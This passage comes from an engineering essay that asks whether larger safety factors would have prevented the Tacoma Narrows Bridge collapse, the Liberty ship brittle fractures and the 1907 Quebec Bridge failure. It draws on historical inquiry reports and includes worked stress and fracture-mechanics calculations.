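Wind had destroyed suspension bridges before. Griggs lists three in North America, at Wheeling, Lewiston-Queenston and Niagara-Clifton, and says the literature of the day documented them well. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a history of such failures. He wrote that the motion seemed new to modern engineers, but that earlier cases "had simply been forgotten". WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the state's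 transport department, quotes Finch and explains that engineers could forget because the last of these major failures was in 1889 and the leading designers of the 1930s blamed the early collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship.

By 1940, aircraft engineers had a theory of flutter. Wings and tails had fluttered on First World War planes. *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) dates the first attempts at a theory to the 1920s and reliable equations for thin wings to the mid and late 1930s.

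The equations aviation engineers used for wings would not have given the bridge designers the right answer, because air flows smoothly around a thin wing but breaks away from a blunt bridge deck. A Columbia professor applied the wing theory to Tacoma in the late 1940s, which Scanlan considered a clear misuse. Scanlan and two students developed workable equations for bridge decks only around 1970, and even these depended on measurements from models.

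Nobody could have calculated the bridge's flutter speed before it was built, but a model test was possible in 1938 and could have revealed the danger. Earlier failures gave the designers a reason to run one. Farquharson's team saw the twisting within months of starting work. After the collapse, Dunn, a professor at Caltech, measured how the damping of a model deck changed with wind speed, and his results were ready for the federal report of March 1941.

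Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) were more forgiving in the federal report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. In their conclusions, which Griggs (2022) reprints in full in a second article, they described the bridge as well designed against all the static forces engineers usually considered. They knew that wind had wrecked much lighter and shorter suspension bridges, but wrote that people had not realised it could do the same to one this large. They added that the funding agencies were entirely justified in trusting such experienced consultants.

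Othmar Ammann was not a detached judge, because he had worked extensively with Moisseiff and their Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York also moved in the wind, though less. Ammann later wrote that neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide when a structure goes beyond anything built before, and that some failures come with progress. This is hard to reconcile with another of the report's conclusions, that existing knowledge was enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span. If that was true in March 1941, before the further research the report called for, it was very nearly true in 1938. An engineer who did not understand how wind affected the bridge could still have built a stiffer and heavier deck.

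Tacoma Narrows therefore belongs mainly with the failures in which somebody knew of the danger but the designers did not use that knowledge. Nobody knew the exact mechanism, but that is a better excuse for not calculating its effects than for not running a test, especially when the bridge's proportions were so far outside those of earlier bridges.

### Protection that nobody had counted

The older bridges had been safer in the wind partly by accident. Roebling's precautions were deliberate, but by the 1930s, according to WSDOT, engineers thought of stiffening trusses as a way to control movement from traffic and temperature, and believed that wind had almost nothing to do with it. The trusses still steadied decks against the wind. Hansson's side of the dispute relies on this kind of spillover.

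Deflection theory then showed that much of this steel was unnecessary for the failure modes in the calculation, so Moisseiff could remove it without lowering any safety factor that a reviewer would check. The reviewers made an easy mistake when they took the George Washington Bridge as evidence that a long span could do without a truss. That bridge stood without one because its enormous weight kept it steady, whereas the Tacoma Narrows deck was unusually light.

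Eldridge's trusses would probably have saved the bridge. Engineers who studied that design told WSDOT it would have stayed stable in the wind of 7 November. The extra steel would have cost several million dollars, and a calculation of static loads could not have justified the expense.

However, a deep truss did not guarantee stability in wind. The Golden Gate Bridge had one, and a heavier deck, yet a model of its deck section also twisted violently in a wind tunnel in the 1950s. After a storm shook the bridge badly, its owners added horizontal bracing around 1955, but Scanlan still rated its stability in a crosswind as only marginally acceptable. The extra weight and stiffness of older decks did protect them, but nobody knew by how much, so engineers could not tell when a new design had too little of either.

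### What the wind tunnel changed

The replacement bridge opened in 1950 after Farquharson tested models of it. It has open trusses 33 feet deep in place of solid girders, a wider deck, and gratings in the roadway that let air through. According to Invention & Technology, the wind has never damaged it. The Severn Bridge, built later between England and Wales, uses a lighter solution, a shallow hollow deck that its designer shaped in a wind tunnel so that air flows smoothly around it.

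In the usual test, engineers mount a short section of model deck on springs, start it moving and record whether the motion dies away or grows at each wind speed. This measures the total damping directly, without a complete theory of the swirls. They then combine the results with the whole bridge's natural frequencies to calculate the wind speed at which it would flutter. WSDOT notes that the US government now requires wind-tunnel analysis for every bridge built with federal money. RWDI's *Evaluating parallel bridges through wind tunnel studies and analysis* describes how, when Washington State planned a second bridge beside the 1950 one, engineers also checked how the new deck would change the wind reaching the old one.

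In 2002, Scanlan knew of no comparable disaster since 1940, although many bridges had moved in the wind. That is a good record, but the tests assume that air behaves around a small model in a slow wind tunnel as it does around a full-sized deck, and Scanlan called this assumption mostly unverified. Models can give misleading results. The 1941 investigators, for example, got a sensible critical wind speed from a section of deck but not from a complete model at 1/234 scale.

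Wind tunnel tests also cannot reveal feedback that does not involve wind, such as the feedback between walkers and the deck on London's Millennium Bridge. Designers can still overlook flutter when they do not think of their structure as a bridge. Cheruku gives the example of solar panels that turn on a single long axis to follow the sun, which can start to twist in the wind even when almost flat.

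## Could a strength test have shown it? Brittle fracture in welded Liberty ships

To approve steel plate for American merchant ships in the Second World War, inspectors pulled one sample apart to measure its strength and how far it stretched, and bent another without heating it. Neither sample was notched or cold. By the spring of 1946, about one in five of the welded ships in the wartime programme had cracked, and a few had broken in two.

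Williams and Ellinger (1949), in *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, tested plates from 48 cracked vessels at the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory. They concluded that the plates would probably have passed the acceptance tests. A few narrowly missed the limits, but these shortfalls were unrelated to how the plates had failed at sea.

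More than half of the ships in the programme were Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels that yards could build very quickly. A special Senate committee's report, *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), traced the design to a British tramp steamer at least 25 years old. The biggest change in construction from the British ship was to weld the plates instead of riveting them. Almen argued in *Brittle Structural Failures With Emphasis on Welded Ships* (1953) that this change had weakened the hulls so much that the designers' ample factor of safety fell below one.

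### Nearly a thousand cracked ships, eight lost

A US Navy Board of Investigation completed its final report in July 1946, and the government published it the next year. The Board found fractures in 970 of the 4,694 welded merchant ships it considered, according to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from TWI, a British welding institute. Most of the damage was limited. Cushing's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality* (2016) gives the Board's figures for the worst cases. The main deck or the bottom fractured completely on 25 ships, eight of which sank or were abandoned at sea, and 26 people died. Cushing was writing for a health-care company founded by Kaiser, the shipbuilder, but the figures support the defence that very few ships broke up.

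Other published counts look inconsistent with these. *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008) summarises a book that draws on the Board's report. *Time* covered a wartime Senate hearing on Liberty ships, and Kiel University's *The Liberty Ships* has figures up to 1953.

| Source | Ships and period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| TWI and Cushing | 4,694 ships of several types, to spring 1946 | 970 ships with fractures, 25 with complete fractures |
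| Sinclair | about 5,000 ships, to spring 1946 | 972 ships, 1,442 incidents |
| Williams and Ellinger | November 1942 to March 1946 | 132 major casualties, over 1,300 lesser ones |
| Time | 1,917 Liberty ships, to February 1944 | 62 with serious structural failures |
| Kiel University | about 4,700 ships, to 1953 | 1,250 with fractures, 230 serious fractures, 12 ships broken in two |

Some ships cracked more than once, so incidents outnumber ships. The 132 major and 1,300-odd lesser casualties add up to roughly the 1,442 incidents. The totals for 1953 are higher at least partly because the ships had spent seven more years at sea. Williams and Ellinger also mention at least 15 ships that broke in two or were total losses, but their count includes cases up to June 1947 and is not limited to the wartime programme.

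*Fracture*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, gives the common figure that about 30 percent of the early Liberty ships suffered catastrophic fractures, and 5 percent after design changes. If "catastrophic" means that the hull broke, 30 percent is far too high, because complete fractures affected about 0.5 percent of all the ships the Board considered. The 30 percent figure is believable as the share of early ships that had cracks of any size.

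### The tanker at the dock

The best-known ship of the programme to break was the Schenectady, a 152-metre tanker rather than a Liberty ship. At 11 p.m. on 16 January 1943, just after completing its sea trials, it lay in still water at its builder's dock in Portland, Oregon. The water was about 4°C and the air −3°C. The deck and both sides split amidships with a bang that people heard a mile away. Only the bottom plating held, and the hull hinged on it until the middle of the ship rose clear of the water.

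TWI gives the calculated stress in the deck as 68 newtons per square millimetre. The specification for most wartime hull plate called for a tensile strength of at least 58,000 pounds per square inch, which is 400 newtons per square millimetre, and a yield point of at least half the tensile strength. A plate that only just met both limits would therefore yield at 200. This gives the deck a factor of safety of at least

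200 / 68 = 2.9

against yielding, and nearly 6 against tearing apart in the way a tensile sample does.

In the conclusions that Cushing reprints, the Board accepted the usual method of calculating hull stress and rated the ships' overall strength as satisfactory. It blamed the fractures on notches, combined with steel that was sensitive to notches at the ships' operating temperatures. In 1949 the Ship Structure Committee, a joint body of government agencies and the American Bureau of Shipping, saw no reason in later casualties to amend the Board's conclusions.

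### How the causes combined

When ordinary steel is warm, the metal at the tip of a notch stretches a little, which blunts the notch and spreads the load. When the steel is cold enough, its crystals split instead. This change, called the ductile-to-brittle transition, can take place over a fairly narrow temperature range.

Pellini and Puzak (1963), in *Fracture Analysis Diagram Procedures for the Fracture-Safe Engineering Design of Steel Structures*, showed that the way wartime ship plate broke depended on its temperature. They put a small brittle weld on each plate to start a crack, laid the plate over a circular die and set off an explosive above it. At 20°F (−7°C) the plate broke flat, without bulging. Above about 70°F (21°C) it bulged first, and the cracks stopped short of the rim. At 160°F (71°C) it formed a deep bowl with only short tears.

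Most of the fractures that Williams and Ellinger studied happened between 30 and 40°F (about −1 to 4°C), and every one started at some kind of notch. About half of the serious fractures in Liberty ships began at the square corners of the cargo hatches. Other cracks began at a ladder opening cut by hand with a torch, the blunt end of a stiffening bar, or a drop of stray weld metal.

Engineers already had a way to estimate what a sharp corner does. In 1913 the engineer Charles Inglis had shown Britain's Institution of Naval Architects that the stress at the end of an elliptical hole is

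σ × (1 + 2√(a/ρ)),

where σ is the stress in the plate far from the hole, a is half the length of the hole and ρ is the radius of its tip. For a hole 200 millimetres long with a tip radius of 1 millimetre, the stress at the tip is 21 times the general stress. With a radius of 25 millimetres it is 5 times. A hatch isn't an ellipse, but rounding its corners helps for the same reason, and shipyards later did so.

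Bad welding started many cracks too. In the Schenectady, the fracture began at a defective weld in a place where the design already concentrated stress. According to TWI, half the fractures in tankers of its type started in welds away from any such place. But Williams and Ellinger thought that people often blamed welding for cracks caused by the shape of the structure, because ships need a lot of welding where that shape changes. Torch cutting could also damage sound plate, and notched samples from near a cut edge absorbed up to 48 percent less energy than samples from the interior.

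Maritime Reporter (2014) attributes the hatch-corner cracks to fatigue. That is doubtful, because Williams and Ellinger found no marks of fatigue in any of the hull plates they examined, and one of the ships they studied had cracked a minute after launch.

Welding also let cracks travel farther. In a riveted hull, a crack that reaches the edge of one plate has to start again in the next. Welded plates form one continuous sheet of steel, so a crack can run across the deck and down the sides. To stop the cracks, shipyards cut a slot along the deck and riveted a strap over it, and these crack arrestors worked very well. Williams and Ellinger inferred that the cracks had spread because a crack is itself a very sharp notch, which advances as the crack grows. If the cracks had spread because the remaining plates were too weak to take over the load, a slot would hardly have stopped them.

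Riveted seams had therefore protected older ships in a way that strength calculations did not include, much as deep trusses had steadied older suspension bridges. Before the Board reported, the Senate committee had counted eliminating the overlapping plates as an advantage because it saved weight.

### What the notched bars showed

Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, studied the fractures for Britain during the war. Her work showed that the steel turned brittle in the cold, so bad welding could not be the whole explanation. She also developed a test in which engineers cut notches in both edges of a full-thickness strip of plate and pull it apart at a series of temperatures. The broken faces show the temperature at which the steel changes from tearing to splitting. Like the acceptance test, this was a tensile test, but it added notches and cold.

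Williams and Ellinger used the Charpy test. A pendulum hits a small bar with a V-shaped notch, and its swing after the blow shows how much energy the bar absorbed in breaking. They sorted the ships' plates by whether a fracture had started in them, run right through them or stopped in them. The averages at the temperature of each ship's failure were:

| Thickness of plate | Where fractures started | Where fractures stopped |
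|---|---|---|
| 3/4 inch or more | 7.0 foot-pounds (9.5 joules) | 11.0 foot-pounds (14.9 joules) |
| Under 3/4 inch | 5.9 foot-pounds (8.0 joules) | 12.2 foot-pounds (16.5 joules) |

Each average comes from only eight or nine plates, and the ranges overlap somewhat. Sea conditions and the stress on each plate also varied in ways nobody had measured. But the difference is in the same direction in both rows. Williams and Ellinger also recorded the temperature at which each steel absorbed 15 foot-pounds. In ordinary service, fractures had started only in plates for which that temperature was at least 69°F (21°C), so those plates were brittle even on a mild spring day.

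The tensile results did not separate the plates in this way. A clearer example from the same study is a 100-pound anchor that snapped when a motor lifeboat used it in a storm. Samples of its steel stretched by half their length before breaking, which is excellent ductility by the usual measure. At room temperature, notched bars of the same steel absorbed about 4 foot-pounds and broke with no sign of stretching.

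### How long a crack can a deck carry?

The modern calculation starts from the stress intensity at the tip of a crack:

K = σ√(πa).

Here σ is the general stress in the plate, a is half the length of a crack that goes right through a wide plate, and K measures how severely the crack loads the metal at its tip. The crack runs when K reaches the toughness of the steel, Kc, which engineers find by breaking cracked samples. Setting K equal to Kc and solving for the full length of the crack gives

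critical length = 2a = (2/π) × (Kc/σ)².

Suppose, with invented figures, that a deck plate yields at 210 N/mm² and carries a stress of 70 N/mm², a third of its yield stress. On a cold night its toughness is 50 N/mm²·√m. The critical crack length is then (2/π) × (50/70)² = 0.32 metres.

| Case | Stress | Factor against yielding | Toughness | Critical crack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plate | 70 | 3 | 50 | 0.32 metres |
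| Cold plate, stress halved | 35 | 6 | 50 | 1.3 metres |
| Warm plate | 70 | 3 | 150 | 2.9 metres |
| Plate twice as thick, with half the toughness | 35 | 6 | 25 | 0.32 metres |

Doubling the factor of safety halves the stress, which makes the critical crack four times as long. This is another example of the spillover that Hansson's side relies on. But warming the plate helps more than doubling the factor, and in the last row of the table doubling it has no benefit.

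Restraint from the metal around a crack tip is only one reason thicker plate can be less tough. Williams and Ellinger cut bars of the same size from all their plates, and the thick plates were still generally more brittle than thin ones of similar composition and strength. Thick plate cools more slowly after rolling, which tends to leave coarser grains. *Fracture Toughness of Ship Steels* notes in its abstract that thin plate does not guarantee toughness, and the lowest average in the Charpy results came from thin plates.

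A crack 32 centimetres long should be visible to an inspector. But the local stress at a hatch corner may be three times the general stress, and a crack within that small region needs to be only a ninth as long, or under 4 centimetres, to cause a fracture. This estimate is rough because the steel there is close to yielding.

Pellini and Puzak found a lower limit of stress, somewhere between 34 and 55 newtons per square millimetre, below which a brittle crack could not keep running because the steel released too little energy to drive it. The stress in the Schenectady's deck was 68. A larger safety factor that doubled the steel would have lowered the stress to 34 at the same load and might have stopped the fracture at the dock. It would not have made the ship safe in a cold storm, when waves bend the hull much harder. The added steel would also have reduced the cargo the ship could carry,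 and a riveted strap was a far cheaper way to stop a crack.

### Did the ships give birth to fracture mechanics?

The theory behind the formula dates from 1921, before the ships were built, when A. A. Griffith, an engineer at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, tried to explain why glass breaks at a small fraction of the strength its atomic bonds should give it. Griffith reasoned that when a crack grows, the stretched material around it relaxes and releases energy, while making new surfaces uses energy. Growth releases more energy in a longer crack, so beyond a certain length the crack grows by itself. Griffith burst glass tubes and bulbs with cracks of known length and found, as the theory predicts, that the breaking stress was inversely proportional to the square root of the crack length.

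Griffith's energy balance did not work for steel, because even a brittle fracture in steel deforms a thin layer of metal, which takes far more energy than creating the crack surfaces. In the late 1940s George Irwin, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and the physicist Egon Orowan separately proposed adding that energy to the balance. In 1957 Irwin described the problem in terms of the stress near the crack tip, which led to the stress intensity factor, K. Engineers could then measure toughness on a small sample and apply the result to a ship or an aircraft.

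Many accounts credit the wartime fractures with starting the field of fracture mechanics. *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)*, a set of university lectures, uses them to explain why the field arose after the war. TWI more cautiously calls them a significant impetus to the study of brittle fracture. The cautious version is better because Irwin had come to the subject through projectiles and armour plate, and some of the first practical uses of the theory were on aircraft cabins and steam-turbine rotors.

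The ship investigation led more directly to a different method, which was to find the temperature at which a steel turned brittle and keep the structure warmer than that. Pellini and Puzak, who worked at the same laboratory as Irwin, wrote that this method could not account for the size of a flaw or the stress on it. Pellini did not combine it with fracture mechanics until 1961. The central idea of fracture mechanics came from research on glass, although the ships gave governments a reason to fund research on fracture.

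### An old danger and an old test

Brittle fracture of steel was known before 1943. In 1886 a 250-foot riveted steel water tower on Long Island split while its builders were filling it for an acceptance test. A welded bridge at Hasselt, in Belgium, collapsed in 1938. Cases on land were common enough to fill the 49 pages of *A Critical Survey of Brittle Fracture in Carbon Plate Steel Structures* (Shank, 1953), which covers structures other than ships. The Charpy test had existed since about 1900.

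After the Schenectady broke, Time reported that nobody knew the cause. Four months later, in May 1943, the Bureau of Standards told the Coast Guard that most hot-rolled steels are sensitive to notches at low temperatures, and recommended smoother shapes and better welding. Its staff had reproduced the same kind of fracture years earlier, while investigating a broken aircraft part. By June 1945 the Bureau was calling ordinary tension tests "wholly inadequate" for inspecting steel. This knowledge had not reached the people who wrote the specification for ship plate. In this respect the ships resemble the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

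The specification can be defended. Riveted ships had worked well enough with steel of this quality, and before the fractures nobody knew what Charpy energy a welded hull needed. The Charpy test was also sensitive to small machining errors. When a machinist accidentally cut some notches 0.008 inches too shallow, the bars absorbed 56 percent more energy at 30°F. A cruder rule based on the steel's chemistry would have been worse. Williams and Ellinger calculated that requiring at least 1.8 times as much manganese as carbon would have rejected half of their 72 plates, including a third of the less brittle ones, when the Allies badly needed ships.

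Someone could still have pulled a few notched, chilled samples of plate before the yards welded thousands of hulls. Such a test would have shown that steel with a good tensile result could snap with little warning. It could not have set an exact limit, but the yards did not need one to round hatch corners and add riveted straps. The Board credited changes to the ships' structure, improved designs and better work in the yards with ending the epidemic of fractures, while the specifications still allowed notch-sensitive steel.

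By the early 1950s, engineers were using 15 foot-pounds as a reference for ship plate, but this limit held only for the steels it was based on. TWI reports that steels with different alloying, grain size or heat treatment had to absorb more energy than this to be safe. Brittle fracture also remained a problem. The Ship Structure Committee's *Ship Fracture Mechanisms Investigation* (1990) examined 16 more recent cases, including brittle fractures and complete hull failures, and found that small fatigue cracks that people ignored had often led to major fractures.

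## Would a larger factor have saved the Quebec Bridge?

The steel in the Quebec Bridge was good, unlike the plate in the cracked ships. The southern half of the bridge fell into the St Lawrence River during construction on 29 August 1907, killing 75 of the 86 men at work. The wreck contained more than 700 steel tension bars, and investigators found only one of them broken. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) describes two separate faults in the design. The designers underestimated the weight of the bridge, and they made the bracing inside its main compression members too weak.

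The Quebec Bridge was to be the longest cantilever bridge in the world, with a main span of 1,800 feet. Each main pier carried a tower, with an anchor arm running 500 feet back towards the shore and a cantilever arm running 562.5 feet out over the river. A 675-foot span was to hang between the two cantilever arms. The weight over the river stretched the top edge of each arm and squeezed the bottom edge, called the lower chord.

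### A weight that nobody recalculated

The Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania bid in 1899 to build a span of 1,600 feet. The next year Theodore Cooper, a leading New York engineer advising the client, recommended 1,800 feet because piers nearer the shore would be quicker to build and less exposed to ice. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse a Preventable Failure Part 1* mentions speculation that Cooper also wanted to beat Scotland's Forth Bridge, whose spans are 1,710 feet.

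A bridge must carry its own weight, so designers have to estimate that weight before they can size the parts. They then calculate the weight of the parts they have drawn and repeat the process until the two figures agree. Peter Szlapka, Phoenix's designing engineer, did not repeat the process. In April 1904 he expected the bridge to weigh at most about 62.7 million pounds, and the workshops began making the steelwork that July. By early 1905 the drawings would have given the weight of the anchor arm to within one or two percent, but the Commission found no sign that anyone had added it up.

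Cooper learned of the error in February 1906 from an inspector's report on the steel. By then the workshops had finished the anchor arm, the tower and part of the cantilever arm, and more than half of the anchor arm was standing. He judged the higher stresses still safe and let the work continue. The whole bridge would have weighed about 74.1 million pounds.

Griggs writes in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* that Szlapka designed the anchor arm using weights for the rest of the bridge that he had never increased from the 1,600-foot version. The Commission's figures suggest that this account is too simple. The 1899 tender allowed for about 51 million pounds of steel, and by 1904 the forecast weight had risen by more than a fifth, though not by enough. The commissioners accepted that the first guess for such an unusual bridge was likely to be wrong, but they blamed the designers for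 not correcting it.

Later accounts put the error at 7 percent or at 18 percent, and both figures can be right, because the first is for stress and the second is for weight. The final weight was 18 percent above the forecast of April 1904. Stress rose less, because trains, wind and snow also contribute to it. The bridge's own weight caused about two-thirds of the stress in the main members, so 18 percent more weight would mean roughly 12 percent more stress. Cooper estimated 7 percent extra stress before anyone knew the final weight. Using the actual weights, the Commission found that the stress in the main chords near the piers was a full 10 percent higher than the designers had calculated.

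### Why a long bridge mostly carries itself

Suppose that engineers enlarge a bridge without changing its proportions. The steel in each part has to grow with the force on the part and with its length, and the engineers can use less steel if they allow a higher stress. So

W = c × S × (W + L) / f,

where W is the weight of the bridge, L is everything else it carries, S is the span, f is the allowed stress and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by W + L gives

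W / (W + L) = c × S / f.

The left-hand side is the bridge's own share of the total load. It was about two-thirds at Quebec, which fixes the constant and gives these rough results:

| Span | Allowed stress | Bridge's share of the load | Steel per ton of other load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 feet | as at Quebec | 33% | 0.5 tons |
| 1,600 feet | as at Quebec | 59% | 1.45 tons |
| 1,800 feet | as at Quebec | 67% | 2 tons |
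| 1,800 feet | lower, for a factor 10% larger | 73% | 2.75 tons |
| 1,800 feet | lower, for a factor 25% larger | 83% | 5 tons |

At a span of 900 feet, an 18 percent error in the bridge's weight would raise the total load by only 6 percent. The table also shows that a larger factor requires much more steel in a very long bridge, because most of the added steel carries other added steel. With a factor 50 percent larger, the bridge's own share of the load reaches 100 percent, and no amount of steel is enough.

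Engineers can escape this limit by changing the shape of the bridge or using better steel. The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) notes that the Forth Bridge's compression members were made of steel about 25 percent stronger than Quebec's. The designers of the Blackwell's Island Bridge in New York, working at the same time as Szlapka, used nickel steel for some tension members.

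Cooper used ordinary steel but raised the allowed stress. He permitted about 21,000 pounds per square inch under ordinary loads and 24,000 under extreme ones, when the usual figure, according to Griggs, was 16,000. The Commission believed his stresses for ordinary loads had no precedent in bridge engineering. Cooper apparently expected the steel to behave elastically up to 32,000, but the Commission thought the real limit in the built-up chords might not be much above 27,000.

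### Four ribs that had to act as one

Each of the largest lower chords consisted of four upright steel ribs, side by side. Each rib was about 54 inches deep, just under 4 inches thick and 57 feet long. Light steel bars, called latticing, ran diagonally across the top and bottom of the chord and were riveted to the ribs to make all four act as one column.

If the ends of a slender column are free to pivot, it buckles at a stress of

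π²E / (length / r)².

Here E is the stiffness of steel, about 29 million pounds per square inch, and r is the radius of gyration, which measures how far the steel lies from the centre line of the column. A single flat plate of the same length and thickness as a rib buckles sideways at about 700 pounds per square inch. If the four ribs bend together, the length is only about 35 times r and the formula gives more than 200,000 pounds per square inch, so the column would crush before it buckled. The real ribs had stiffening angles along their edges and firmer ends than the single plate, but they still depended heavily on the latticing.

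Latticing has little to do while a column is straight and evenly loaded. Once the column bows, the thrust no longer runs along its centre line and the lattice bars have to resist a sideways force. Szlapka calculated this force for one of the bent chords on the day of the collapse, and later sent the Commission a similar calculation. He took a cross-section of 780 square inches, a stress of 18,000 pounds per square inch and an average bend of 1.5 inches. Half the length of the chord is 342 inches, so the sideways force is

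780 × 18,000 × 1.5 / 342 = about 61,600 pounds.

By this calculation, the lattice rivets were already at 18,000 pounds per square inch, the most the specification allowed. Tests in 1904 had shown that riveted joints begin to give between 12,000 and 15,000. When a joint gives, the chord can bow further, which puts more force on the rivets. At a bend of 2.25 inches, the same calculation gives 27,000. The Commission thought the theory behind the calculation very questionable, but could not understand why engineers who had used it to design the bridge ignored the danger it showed.

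After the collapse, Phoenix built a one-third-scale copy of the chord, and William Burr, an engineering professor, supervised its test in November 1907. As the load increased in steps, observers measured the lattice bars and tapped the rivets with a hammer. They found one loose rivet and no other sign of trouble. At a reading of 26,850 pounds per square inch, the lattice rivets sheared and the ribs buckled. Three engineers watching closely could not tell which part had failed first. The copy bent in the direction in which a properly joined column would have been stiffer.

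Friction in the testing machine had made the reading too high, and the model's small rivets were stronger for their size than the real ones. After a rough correction for both, Burr put the strength at about 19,000 pounds per square inch, close to the stress in the real chord when it failed. The Commission thought that a chord in service would fail at a lower stress than the model because it would be loaded less evenly.

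### August 1907

On 6 August Norman McLure, a young engineer who inspected the construction for the client and reported to Cooper, wrote that two ribs were out of line at a joint in the cantilever arm. Cooper telegraphed Phoenix to ask how the ribs had bent. John Deans, the company's chief engineer, replied that the workshop had no doubt caused it. McLure was fairly sure that the ribs had bent under load. Cooper thought a hanging beam might have hit them, but McLure found no evidence of a blow. The letters went on for three weeks while the workers kept adding steel to the suspended span, which increased the thrust in the chords.

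On 27 August McLure and a Phoenix engineer measured a chord in the anchor arm, A9-L, and found a rib 2.25 inches out of line, up from 0.75 inches about a week earlier. The men on the bridge were already anxious, so the engineers sent the measurements by post instead of by telegraph. The foreman said he would stop work, then changed his mind overnight. E. A. Hoare, the client's chief engineer, let him continue, partly because he feared the workers would leave for the season, and sent McLure to New York to see Cooper.

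McLure reached Cooper late in the morning of 29 August. At 12:16 Cooper telegraphed Phoenix's office in Pennsylvania: "Add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts." He believed work at the bridge had already stopped. McLure had promised to telegraph the site as well, but did not. Deans read Cooper's message at about three o'clock and waited for McLure to arrive. Just after they agreed to leave the decision until the next morning, the bridge fell in no more than 15 seconds. The Commission concluded that nothing anyone did after 27 August could have saved the bridge, but that better judgement might have saved the men.

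### How much margin would have been enough?

Based on tests of smaller columns, the Commission judged it unsafe to expect the Quebec chords to carry more than 32,000 pounds per square inch. It recommended limiting the stress in any compression member of a great public structure to half the member's strength, or 16,000 pounds per square inch for these chords. The table shows the factor of safety under each limit if the ribs had acted as one column.

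| Limit | Stress in the chord | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper's, for extreme loads | 24,000 | 1.33 |
| Cooper's, with the weight error | 26,400 | 1.21 |
| Commission's | 16,000 | 2.00 |
| Commission's, with the same percentage error | 17,600 | 1.82 |

A moderately larger safety factor would have absorbed the weight error, since ten percent more strength would have brought the main chords near the piers back to the stresses the designers expected. C. C. Schneider, a consulting engineer who reviewed the design for the government, found that stresses exceeded the specification by 11 to 20 percent in the chords of the anchor arm, up to 24 percent in the lower chords of the cantilever arm, and 57 percent in one other member. A quarter more strength would therefore have been enough almost everywhere if it had added no weight, but at this span it would have added a great deal.

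The Commission found that the bridge would have had to be condemned because of the weight error even if the lower chords had been strong enough. With a factor of 1.21, it might still have stood for years, but some of its steel would have been close to its elastic limit under the heaviest loads. In August 1904, before anyone knew of the error, Cooper checked the lower chord for an even harsher combination of loads, found a stress of 26,500 pounds per square inch, and wrote that this was "all right". Adding 10 percent for the error gives about 29,000, which is probably beyond the elastic limit.

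The latticing needed to be much stronger. A chord that failed at 19,000 pounds per square inch would have had to be 39 percent stronger just to carry 26,400, a factor of 1, and 2.8 times as strong to reach a factor of 2. If the designers had lowered the allowed stress to 16,000, they would have put the extra steel in the ribs, making them at least 50 percent thicker. This would not have reduced the total thrust in the chord, and the added weight would have increased it. For the same bend, the weak lattice rivets would therefore have faced at least as much sideways force as before.

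Thicker ribs would have bowed less, so a larger factor would have given some protection against this failure, but probably not much. The flat plate that buckles at 700 pounds per square inch would buckle at only about 1,600 if it were 50 percent thicker. The designers could also have met a larger factor by thickening the ribs and leaving the latticing unchanged. The Commission noted that they had given A9-L and a chord near the shore about the same latticing, although A9-L had 781 square inches of steel and the other chord had 301. Heavier lattice bars with more rivets would have cost far less than a larger factor on the whole bridge and would have done more good.

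Engineers in 1904 had limited evidence from which to predict this. The Commission collected 176 earlier column tests, but the largest column tested had a cross-section of less than 33 square inches, about a twenty-fourth of A9-L's. Engineers also had no generally accepted formula for latticing. Schneider did not think this excused the design, because he believed engineers could calculate the forces in lattice bars accurately enough to make them safe. The Commission also found that the Quebec chord had less latticing for its size, and less rivet area, than the chords of any earlier bridge in its comparison.

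A test would have avoided the argument about formulas. Phoenix's sister company owned the world's most powerful compression-testing machine, and Phoenix's president had ordered that the engineers be given any special tests they requested. They tested 78 full-sized tension bars but no model of a compression chord. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse a Preventable Failure Part 2* reports that Cooper turned down an offer of money for testing because time was short. Yet Phoenix built and broke the one-third model within three months of the collapse. The designers, like those of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge a generation later, lacked a reliable theory but could have learned of the danger from a model.

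### Two engineers, or the way the work was organised?

The Commission attributed the failure to errors of judgement by Cooper and Szlapka. It ruled out neglect of duty, a wish to economise and a lack of common professional knowledge. The historian Eda Kranakis argued in 2004 that this verdict conflicted with much of the inquiry's own evidence. In her view, the way the project was organised contributed directly to the weak chords, the high stresses and the wrong weight, so these were more than accidental oversights by two men.

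The Commission's appendices give her a good deal of support. The client had so little money that almost no design work took place between 1900 and 1903. Once the government guaranteed the funds, everyone hurried, and in March 1904 Deans told Szlapka to push the work "with the utmost despatch". The commissioners thought the workshops' pressure for drawings had helped prevent a recalculation of the weight. They also called it a mistake for the client not to have an experienced bridge engineer as chief engineer, and wrote that on 28 August nobody within reach of the bridge was competent to deal with the crisis.

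The project nearly had an independent check. In 1903 the government's chief engineer of railways proposed to hire a bridge expert to examine the plans. Cooper wrote, "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." Phoenix supported him, and the government's approval of the drawings became a formality. A checker might not have spotted the weak latticing, given the state of knowledge, but anyone reading the specification would have seen that the assumed weight must not be less than the actual weight, and could have compared the two with simple arithmetic.

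Cooper's objection is hard to assign to one side of the dispute because it was one man's error of judgement and also shaped the organisation that let later errors through. Researchers surveying human error would probably classify the collapse as a design error in either case. As with the FC Twente stadium roof, the organisational explanation is more useful for preventing another collapse, but it does not by itself explain why the bridge fell when it did. Designers of ordinary bridges often skipped the second weight calculation without harm because they knew the weight closely enough from experience, but they had no such experience with a span of 1,800 feet.

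A different company built the replacement bridge, whose central span fell into the river in 1916 while workers were lifting it into place.

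## Would a larger factor have saved the Hyatt Regency walkways?

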